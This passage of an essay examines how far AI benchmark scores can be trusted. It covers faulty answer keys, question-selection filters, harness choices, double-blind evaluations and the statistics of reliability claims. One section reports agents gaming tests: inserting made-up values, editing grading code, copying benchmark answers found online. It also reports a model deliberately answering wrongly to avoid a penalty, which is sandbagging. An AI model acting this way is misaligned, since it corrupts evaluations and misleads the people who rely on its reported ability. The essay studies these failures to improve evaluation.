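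If no model could pass those 82 tasks fairly, the highest fair score would be 83.6%. The best models had reached 80.9%, so the benchmark could measure little further progress. The faults also increased the advantage a model could gain from contamination, because a model trained on the human solution could meet requirements that the task didn't state.

OpenAI recommended that developers instead use a harder benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew that advice five months later, after a second audit. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Yet the best score on SWE-bench Pro's 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

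These two figures imply that models passed many of the broken tasks. A model that failed all of them could have scored at most about 70%, so the best model must have passed at least a third of them. It may have remembered some solutions or guessed the hidden requirements. Other tests were too weak and let incomplete solutions through. The human reviewers judged this the most common fault, affecting 9.4% of the benchmark. The same benchmark can therefore overstate a model's ability on some tasks and understate it on others.

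Faulty answer keys had a larger effect on τ-bench, where an earlier audit had led Princeton's researchers to leave out 24 of the 50 airline tasks. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports a separate audit that found errors in 25. In nine of these, the answer key conflicted with the airline's written policy. For instance, it required the agent to cancel a booking when the policy did not allow it, so an agent that obeyed the policy failed. The others had ambiguous instructions, or errors in the database or the grading.

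When Kirgis and colleagues removed the faulty tasks, the average pass^5 of 13 agents (the share of tasks an agent passes in all five attempts) rose from 20.8% to 40.0%. The two averages imply that agents passed faulty tasks five times in a row only about 1.6% of the time. Faulty tasks made up about three-fifths of the cases in which an agent failed at least once. But even on the sound tasks, agents failed at least once in five attempts 60% of the time.

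Wrong answer keys also distort other measures. Rabanser and colleagues found that agents' stated confidence matched their results better on the corrected tasks. An agent that solves a task with high confidence but is marked wrong will look overconfident. However, the agents were not reliably more consistent or robust on the corrected tasks, so faulty tasks do not explain those weaknesses.

Auditors do not always agree on which tasks are faulty. The two τ-bench audits together flagged 29 tasks but agreed on only 20. Many audits start from tasks that models failed, as OpenAI's first one did. *ELT-Bench-Verified* (2026), a corrected version of a data engineering benchmark, is based on an audit of one agent's failed tasks. This approach finds unfair failures but misses undeserved passes. To find those too, auditors should also check a random sample of the passes.

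### Questions chosen because models failed them

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still mislead because of how its designers chose the questions. Humanity's Last Exam has 2,500 questions in more than a hundred academic subjects, on topics such as Roman inscriptions and hummingbird bones. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and contributors (2026) describe in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* how the designers tried each proposed question on several leading models, rejected those the models could answer, and sent the rest to human experts for review.

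In the first published results, GPT-4o scored only 2.7% and OpenAI's reasoning model o1 scored 8.0%. The organisers acknowledge that low scores were "partially by design". A model that helped to select the questions will score close to zero however much it knows, because the filter removed the questions it answered correctly. It scores slightly above zero mainly because its answers vary, so it sometimes gets a question right on the second try. We can therefore learn very little from the 2.7% score about how far GPT-4o was from human experts. *Humanity's First Exam* has a similar filter, with the same effect on the models that helped to choose its questions.

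The filter also makes models look more overconfident than they are. Suppose a model reports 80% confidence in each of 1,000 answers and gets 800 right, so its confidence is exactly justified. If the organisers keep only the 200 questions it got wrong, it will seem to have been 80% confident and wrong every time. Most models in the original results had calibration errors above 70%. Some of that error must come from the selection, though the organisers present it as a failure to recognise uncertainty.

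Scores have since risen. GPT-5 scored 25.3%, and by August 2026 Claude Fable 5 had the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *All evaluations*, at 55.5%. Part of the early rise probably came from new models that did not share every mistake of the models used to filter the questions. That can't explain the later rise from 25.3% to 55.5%, because both models came out after the organisers had chosen the questions. Contamination might explain some of it, since the questions are public. The organisers can check for this with a separate set of questions that they keep private.

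The organisers say that a score near 100% would show expert-level performance on academic questions with definite answers, but would not by itself suggest that a model could do research on its own.

Designers of a hard benchmark can avoid some of these problems by also publishing scores on a random sample of the questions they received, taken before filtering. Readers could then see how much of a low score came from the filter rather than the difficulty of the subject.

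### Tools, effort and attempts

Artificial Analysis got the 55.5% by running Claude Fable 5 at its highest effort setting with an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, as a fallback, so the score does not measure Claude Fable 5 alone. Most scores depend on such choices, as the two ARC-AGI-3 setups showed.

Some of the choices seem trivial. Kirgis and colleagues report that researchers at Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, raised results on a cybersecurity test by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. In another benchmark, an overly strict rule for grading numerical answers led testers to underestimate the accuracy of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025) describes a case in which Claude Opus 4 tried to decline a question it was unsure of, but the grading program treated its response as an answer.

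The amount of text a model may write can affect its score as much as its tools do. On a set of cyberattack exercises, agents' performance kept rising with the logarithm of the number of tokens, up to 50 million. Each doubling therefore added about the same number of points, and a test capped at 5 million tokens would miss the gains from more than three doublings. On Humanity's Last Exam, by contrast, accuracy rose with the length of the reasoning up to about 16,000 tokens and then fell. The organisers grouped answers by length, so the fall may only mean that models wrote more on the questions they found hardest.

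Poor tools generally make a system look less able than it is. A model that lacks a necessary program will fail a task it could otherwise complete. Weak prompts can have the same effect, as Lampinen's grammar tests showed, and so can allowing only one attempt.

But a score from a carefully tuned setup can be too high for other purposes. A customer with an ordinary harness will get worse results than a developer who spent weeks adjusting a harness to the benchmark. Whether a token limit makes a test unfair also depends on the claim. Kirgis and colleagues point out that such a limit distorts a measurement of the best a model can do, but is part of the system if the claim is about that model with that harness and budget.

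Testers can reduce these problems by publishing the setup and raising the budget until the score stops improving. Epoch AI upgraded its harness, test environments and token limits for SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, and models' scores rose significantly. It now allows 2 million tokens of new text per task, plus a separate allowance for text the model rereads. Models reach these limits only in unusual cases, such as when they get stuck in a loop.

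### Passing without doing the task

An automatic grader checks for signs that an agent has done a task, and an agent may produce those signs without doing the task. For example, CORE-Bench asks agents to reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the original code. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* describes an agent that ran into errors and then edited a file to insert made-up values. Agents in other tests have copied a software fix from a later version of the project or changed the code that graded them.

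Newer models do this too. In October 2026, Stewart reported in *The Epoch Brief* that GPT-6 Astra had found a creative way to break Epoch's board game benchmark. In SWE-bench Pro, the tests were weak enough that incomplete solutions could pass on roughly one task in eleven, which gives an idea of how often agents have the opportunity to game a benchmark. It doesn't measure how often they do so, because an agent may submit an incomplete solution by mistake, or write a complete one even though the tests don't require it.

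Agents sometimes recognise that they are taking a test. Kirgis and colleagues report that some agents doing web research found the benchmark's questions and answers online, noted in their reasoning that they had found "a benchmark for testing AI systems", and copied the answers. In one run, however, Claude 3.7 Sonnet found an answer this way and continued without using it, so recognising a test does not always lead to cheating.

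Recognising a test can also lower a model's score. In research by Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 reasoned that it would be penalised for doing too well on physics questions and should answer some incorrectly. Researchers call this sandbagging. These examples show that models can adjust their behaviour to a test, but not how often they do so, because the researchers were looking for such cases and sometimes designed tests to provoke them.

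One remedy is to block the shortcuts. Epoch AI runs SWE-bench Verified without internet access and deletes the project's later history, which contains the human solution. But real programmers use the internet, so blocking a shortcut can also make the test less like their job.

Testers can also read the logs, which record what an agent was told, what it did and how the grader judged it. People cannot read millions of words for every test, but a language model can screen the logs first. When Kirgis and colleagues had GPT-5 look for unfair grading in τ-bench logs, it identified 23 of the 25 faulty tasks. It also flagged 12 tasks that the researchers considered sound, so a person still had to check its findings.

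### Whether a test measures what it claims to

An agent can pass a fairly graded test without cheating and still lack the ability that the score's reader cares about. A test's construct validity is how well it measures the ability it is said to measure.

People often treat SWE-bench Verified as a measure of software engineering skill. METR (2026) tested this by asking four people who maintain projects in the benchmark to review AI-written solutions that the automatic grader had passed. They would have rejected about half, often because the code was hard to read or broke the project's conventions. The four maintainers covered only three of the benchmark's 12 projects, and an author can often fix such problems after a review. But a company that reads the score as the share of problems solved to a professional standard will expect far too much of the system.

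Another result from Kirgis and colleagues is also relevant to the retailer. They examined 13 τ-bench tasks in which a simulated customer presses the agent to break the airline's rules. GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5, but GPT-4 Turbo gave in to the customer roughly four times as often. Both models are old, but two similar models today could seem equally good at customer service until customers learned that one of them often gives in to pressure.

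Eriksson and colleagues reviewed about 100 publications from 2014 to 2024 and found nine reasons for caution about benchmarks. One is weak construct validity, meaning that a benchmark may not measure what it claims to measure. Designers often fail to define what they are measuring. Four tests of fairness in language models, for instance, left terms such as "stereotype" vague. Professional exams have a related problem. They give a lot of weight to recalling facts, which language models do well, and a lawyer's daily work is different from answering exam questions. Once a score becomes a target, developers also have reason to improve the score rather than the ability it is supposed to measure.

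The review by Eriksson and colleagues is a useful guide to what can go wrong with benchmarks, but it cannot show what share of them are sound, because they deliberately collected works mainly about benchmarks' shortcomings.

The computer scientist Moritz Hardt calls benchmarks "the mistake that made machine learning". According to Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), Hardt believes they are fundamentally broken but can be fixed, and has studied why they have driven progress anyway. In 2012, for example, a neural network did far better than other programs at classifying the pictures in a benchmark called ImageNet. That result persuaded many researchers to work on neural networks, which they could do without settling what the score meant about vision in general.

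Ranking systems by benchmark score is easier than measuring their ability. Suppose 30% of the tasks in a benchmark are impossible, and two models can solve 60% and 80% of the rest. Their scores will be 42% and 56%. Both scores understate the models' ability, but the better model still ranks higher.

A ranking becomes unreliable when a fault affects some models more than others. One developer may have trained on the answers, or built its model to work best with its own harness. A bad answer key can even favour the weaker agent, if the key contradicts the policy and the better agent follows the policy. Even a correct ranking does not show that the best model is good enough for the retailer.

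### Secret questions and public audits

Keeping a benchmark's questions private helps prevent contamination. OpenAI now wants experts to write new tasks for private benchmarks instead of taking tasks from public code. But outsiders can't check a private test for errors. In *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards*, Ganhotra (2026) gives the example of the 73.1% score that OpenAI announced for GPT-5.5 on an internal coding benchmark. OpenAI did not disclose what the benchmark contained or how it had checked the tasks.

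Another option is to change the questions, as Apple's researchers did when they replaced the names and numbers in school mathematics problems. This works well when a program can generate a new version and calculate its answer. Creating a new version of a nine-hour workday, with its emails and colleagues, takes much more effort.

Ganhotra proposes that nobody should publish a leaderboard without an audit trail. The trail would include what reviewers found, which unstated requirements the tests enforce, what the designers did to prevent leaks, and a separate score for any part of the benchmark that is cleaner than the rest. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Pro falls short of this standard because the company did not publish its verdict on each task, so other researchers cannot recalculate the scores without the broken tasks.

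Epoch AI launched Benchmark Reviews in October 2026 to provide this kind of information for many benchmarks. Epoch labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed". Outside reviewers have less reason to overlook a benchmark's faults, but they can review only what its designers disclose. Detailed public reviews may also reveal questions and answers that future models will train on. Kirgis and colleagues suggest giving independent evaluators controlled access to the logs, which would allow checking without full publication.

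### Google DeepMind's double-blind pilot

A private test can lose its secrecy the first time someone uses it. If an outside evaluator sends the questions to a model on the developer's servers, the developer could record them. If the developer instead sends the model to the evaluator, it risks leaking the model's valuable weights. Developers have usually dealt with the problem by promising not to keep the questions.

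*Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations* (Isaac, Messing and Lum, 2026) describes a technical alternative that Google DeepMind tried in August. The developer loads the model's weights and the evaluator loads the test questions into a secure enclave, an isolated part of a cloud computer whose contents neither of them can inspect. Cryptographic checks confirm that the agreed protections are in place. The model then answers the questions inside the enclave, without Google seeing the questions or the evaluator seeing the weights.

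The pilot tested a small model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The nonprofit OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* reports that two evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI Safety Institute, ran separate tests with unreleased questions. The parties used OpenMined's software, PySyft, to submit their code and approve each other's. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute had tried a similar arrangement in 2024, but only with a public model and public questions.

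A double-blind test makes it much harder for a developer to collect the questions for later training. It can't undo earlier leaks or stop a developer from training on similar questions. It also doesn't correct errors in the answer key, and may make them harder to find, because the developer can't look at the questions and point out that its model's answer was right. A model inside an enclave can still recognise that it is taking a test.

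Evaluators also have to trust the enclave, which in this case ran on Google's own cloud service. The pilot tested question answering and did not include agents. If an agent had to search the web or use another company's software during the test, those outside services could see part of the task.

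## What evidence a claim of reliable capability needs

Even a sound benchmark with secret questions would not measure how often an agent gets the retailer's own refunds right. The retailer has to test that itself and should define what counts as a failure before the test begins. Otherwise someone can look at a disappointing result and decide that the failed requests were unfair.

### Stating the claim before the test

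Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, apply methods that engineers developed for machines to AI. They hold that a claim of reliability needs a definition of failure, a description of the conditions the system will work in, and evidence from those conditions. For the refund agent, this means writing down six things:

- Task population: all refund requests that customers send by email, in the proportions in which they arrived last year.
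- Conditions: a named version of the model, its harness and instructions, the current refund policy and the real order system.
- Permitted human help: none, except that the agent may hand a request to an employee.
- Success rule: the right amount goes to the right customer under the written policy, and the agent checks the customer's identity first.
- Required rate: wrong decisions reach at most 50 customers in every 10,000.
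- Worst acceptable failure: a wrong payment of $50.

Handovers to a person need a separate scoring rule. Pan and colleagues count a handover as a success when the system recognises that it lacks the information to decide. That is sensible, but an agent that handed over every request would then have a perfect record. The retailer could count a handover as a success only when the policy really is unclear, and limit how many the agent may make.

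Once the claim is clear, it determines the test.

| Claim | Least evidence that supports it | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| "The agent can handle a refund request" | One correct decision without help, checked by someone who knows the policy | How often it succeeds |
| "It usually handles them" | One run on each of a random sample of real requests | Whether the same request would get the same decision again |
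| "It handles them consistently" | Several runs of each request, including reworded versions and runs with failing tools | How it copes with live customers |
| "It does as well as our staff" | Staff and agent decide the same requests, and graders don't know who decided which | Whether either is good enough |
| "It is reliable in deployment" | A field trial that counts every request and audits a random sample of decisions | Whether the result survives the next change of model or policy |
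| "It will never delete our customer records" | A technical block on deletion, and tests of that block | Harm that nobody thought to block |

### What 190 correct decisions out of 200 show

Suppose the retailer draws 200 of last year's requests at random and runs the agent once on each, and the agent decides 190 correctly. The measured success rate is 95%, but another 200 requests would probably give a slightly different figure. A 95% confidence interval shows how far the true rate could plausibly be from the measured one. If many testers each drew their own sample and calculated such an interval, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true rate.

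The usual error bars rely on the central limit theorem (CLT), which says that averages of large samples follow a bell curve. For the refund agent, they give 92.0% to 98.0%. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) shows that this method understates uncertainty in small tests. In simulations with 100 questions, intervals that should have contained the true rate 95% of the time did so only 92.5% of the time. If an agent gets every question right, the method gives an interval of zero width, even when the test has only 20 questions.

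They recommend alternatives that include the Wilson interval. With a measured success rate p, a sample of n requests and z = 1.96 for 95% confidence, it is

(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) ÷ (1 + z²/n)

For 190 correct decisions out of 200, this gives a range of 91.0% to 97.3%. The retailer should therefore expect about 500 wrong decisions in 10,000 requests, though anywhere from about 270 to 900 is plausible.

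The interval applies to the average request. If 2% of requests concern goods sent abroad, a sample of 200 will contain about four of them. Even if the agent decides all four correctly, it could still fail on half of all such requests. If these refunds are large or their rules are complicated, the retailer should test a separate, larger sample of them.

### Why repeated runs add less than they seem to

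If the retailer ran the same 200 requests five times, it could not treat the results as 1,000 independent runs, because failures cluster on particular requests. If the agent made 950 correct decisions in those runs, the Wilson formula with n = 1,000 would give an interval of 93.5% to 96.2%, which would be too narrow.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a sample from a much larger population of possible questions. A score is then uncertain both because some questions are harder than others and because the agent's answers to the same question vary. Repeating the same questions reduces only the second source of uncertainty, so reducing both requires new questions.

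If s is the share of the total variance that comes from differences between requests, then k runs of n requests are worth

n ÷ (s + (1 − s)/k)

independent requests. If the agent always gives the same result on the same request, s is 1 and the five runs are worth no more than the original 200. Only if every request were equally hard would s be 0 and the runs be worth the full 1,000. The scores of the most accurate agent in Princeton's tests imply that s was roughly three-quarters. With that value, the 1,000 runs are worth 250 independent requests, and the interval shrinks only to between 91.6% and 97.1%.

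The repeated runs are still useful for measuring consistency, through pass^5. They just can't replace new requests as evidence of the average rate.

Different requests can also be too similar to count separately. If the retailer took 50 real requests and wrote four versions of each, it would have fewer than 200 independent cases. Similarly, the reading test DROP has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages. Miller found that accounting for the shared passages made the standard error, which measures the uncertainty of the score, about three times larger.

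### What a clean record proves

Suppose a better agent makes no mistakes in its 200 test cases. If its true failure rate is f, the chance of n successes in a row is (1 − f)ⁿ. The highest failure rate still compatible with the result, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5%:

(1 − f)ⁿ = 0.05, so f ≈ 3/n

By what statisticians call the rule of three, 200 trials without a failure show only that the failure rate is probably below 3/200, or 1.5%, which still allows up to 150 wrong decisions in 10,000. To show that the agent fails less than once in 1,000 requests, the retailer needs about 3,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, it needs about 4,700 in total, with no other failures.

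Checking 3,000 decisions at two minutes each would take an employee 100 hours, and the result would apply only to the agent and customers in the test. Pan and colleagues say that evidence is no longer valid when the model, its tools or the documents it consults change, and that someone should document each change and retest whatever it affects. If the developer updates the model every month, the retailer could face another 100 hours of checking each month.

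Customers' behavior changes too. If people discover that the agent pays small claims without asking for a photograph, more of them will make such claims, some of them false. The agent's failure rate can then rise even though nobody has changed the agent. For this reason, Rabanser and colleagues recommend repeating tests at regular intervals as well as after updates.

A field trial can reveal these changes if the retailer records every request, not only the failures. The retailer also has to audit a random sample of decisions, because customers complain about a wrong refusal but seldom about being paid too much.

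Pan and colleagues give an example from self-driving cars tested in California between December 2017 and November 2019. Waymo's cars left self-driving mode 224 times and Zoox's 58 times, but Waymo's rate per 1,000 miles was much lower, at 0.083 compared with 0.593.

Failures in the field also tend to cluster. Waymo's monthly failure counts varied about twice as much as they would if the events were independent. A simple analysis suggested that the failure rate was falling by about 2% a month, but after allowing for the extra variation, Pan and colleagues could not distinguish the trend from no change. A wrong price list could cause a similar cluster in a refund agent's failures, with hundreds of bad decisions in one afternoon.

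### Fair comparisons with people

An AI system that fails 5% of the time may still make fewer mistakes than employees do, so it helps to measure their error rate too. For *Humanity's First Exam*, Kelly and colleagues gave each of 315 candidate questions to four people, who got 80.3% of the answers right. A reviewer examined the 248 wrong answers and attributed 244 to the person rather than to a flawed question. For example, three of four people named a real treaty when asked about an event that never happened.

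The published human score of 90.8% covers only the 136 questions left after the researchers removed those that fewer than three of the four people had solved and those that failed a quality check. The first filter was bound to raise the score. It suits a test of tasks that people find easy, but the published score overstates how well people did on the original questions.

A human baseline also depends on who takes the test. *MBABench-2.0* (2026), a test of building financial spreadsheets, reports no human pass rate. It argues that the rate would vary with the modellers' experience, the time they had and whether a colleague reviewed their work first. It therefore sets its pass mark by what the work requires. The retailer can do the same if it only wants to know whether the agent is good enough, but a claim that the agent matches the retailer's staff needs a measurement of how well they perform.

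*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for AI tests in chemistry and biology, asks developers who compare an AI with people to state how much time the people had, which tools they could use and how their test differed from the AI's. A fair comparison for an AI that handles refunds would use ordinary employees with their usual software and time pressure. If a second employee normally reviews large refunds, the retailer should include that review in the human result.

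Suppose the staff get 196 of the same 200 requests right and the agent gets 190. Whether the difference could be luck depends on which requests each got wrong. If the agent also got the staff's four mistakes wrong, it failed alone on six requests and the staff on none. Two equally good deciders would produce a split at least that uneven only about 3% of the time. If none of the mistakes overlapped, the split would be ten to four, and chance would produce one at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Miller recommends this question-by-question comparison for two models, and the same reasoning applies to an agent and staff.

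### How reliable the agent has to be

The more autonomy an agent has, the higher its success rate must be, because people catch fewer of its errors before they do harm. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that each organisation set its own minimum scores for consistency and safety, which an agent must meet before it moves from a trial into normal use. The next table gives the minimum success rates for the retailer, which accepts 50 wrong decisions in 10,000. It assumes that an employee who checks a decision notices 90% of errors.

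| Human review | Errors caught | Highest acceptable failure rate for the agent | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff check every decision | 90% | 5% | About 60 |
| Staff check a random half | 45% | 0.9% | About 330 |
| Nobody checks | None | 0.5% | About 600 |

The agent that got 190 out of 200 right seems just good enough for the first arrangement. But its true failure rate could be as high as 9.0%, and then the staff would miss 90 wrong decisions in every 10,000 the agent makes. The retailer also needs to measure how many errors its employees notice, for instance by mixing known mistakes into the decisions they check. People may check less carefully once they get used to seeing correct decisions.

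An agent that can identify its doubtful decisions needs less supervision. Rabanser and colleagues describe a system that acts on the half of its decisions it is most confident about and sends the rest to people. If 80% of the refund agent's errors were in the doubtful half, staff who checked only that half would catch 72% of all errors. The agent could then be allowed to fail on 1.8% of requests, twice the rate allowed when staff check a random half.

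The severity of a failure can matter even more than review. Aviation regulators sort failures into classes from minor to catastrophic and set stricter targets for the worse ones. The retailer might tolerate an occasional $10 overpayment but want the chance of losing its customer records to be below one in ten million requests. Showing that would take 30 million trials without a loss, or 300 years of requests at 100,000 a year. A test that long is unrealistic, so the retailer has to make it technically impossible for the system to delete the records.

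### What self-driving cars had to show

In *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research organisation RAND, Kalra and Paddock used the same reasoning to calculate how far self-driving cars would have to travel to show that they are as safe as human drivers. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that its cars' death rate was no higher, a company would need 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

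Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet much longer, about 400 years and 8.8 billion miles. Less severe outcomes are easier to test because they are more common. There were 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so about four million miles without an injury would be enough to show that a car's injury rate was no higher.

Evidence about the worst outcomes has therefore had to come mostly from cars already in service. Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. It reports 95% fewer crashes with a serious injury or a death than human drivers would have had over the same distance, or about three instead of 58. Because this figure combines deaths with serious injuries, it does not show how Waymo compares on deaths alone.

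This comparison uses an unusually careful estimate of the human crash rate. Like the earlier *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025), it covers the same types of vehicle and road as Waymo's data, in the same places. Waymo also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most. For injuries of any severity, it raises the human rate to allow for crashes not reported to the police. Waymo has an interest in the result, but its own crash data comes from reports it must file with the US road safety regulator, so outsiders can repeat the analysis.

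### Whether strict standards would keep out useful systems

A standard can do harm if it delays something better than what people already have. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two scenarios from a model by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves. In one, self-driving cars go on sale in 2020, when they are 10% safer than the average driver, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the other, regulators make everyone wait until 2040 for nearly perfect cars, which save 580,000. Early introduction saved more lives in the long term in all 500 futures the researchers examined.

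This is a good argument against demanding perfection, but it assumes that someone knows the first cars are 10% safer. Researchers would need well over 8.8 billion miles of driving to detect so small a difference in deaths, because 8.8 billion is only enough to measure the death rate to within 20%. The model also assumes that cars improve faster when more of them are on the road, but an AI agent with fixed weights does not automatically improve with use.

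Kalra does not favour releasing cars as soon as they are slightly better than people, because a crash could cause a public backlash that stops the whole industry. Kalra thinks the right time to release them is "probably somewhere in between". RAND also acknowledges that nobody had an accepted way to tell when a car had reached a given level of safety.

The objection does rule out requiring statistical proof, before release, that a very rare disaster will not happen. No company could provide it, whether it makes cars or refund agents. But a company can release a system gradually and limit the damage it could do. Pan and colleagues recommend starting with tasks in which a person confirms the result, and blocking irreversible actions until the safeguards have worked in the field.

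The retailer could use its 95% agent on these terms straight away. Having an employee check every decision would cut the average staff time per refund from three minutes to about 2.15. The checks would also add to the evidence, since at 100,000 requests a year the retailer would have 3,000 checked decisions after 11 days. It could then decide whether to let the agent handle any type of request alone.
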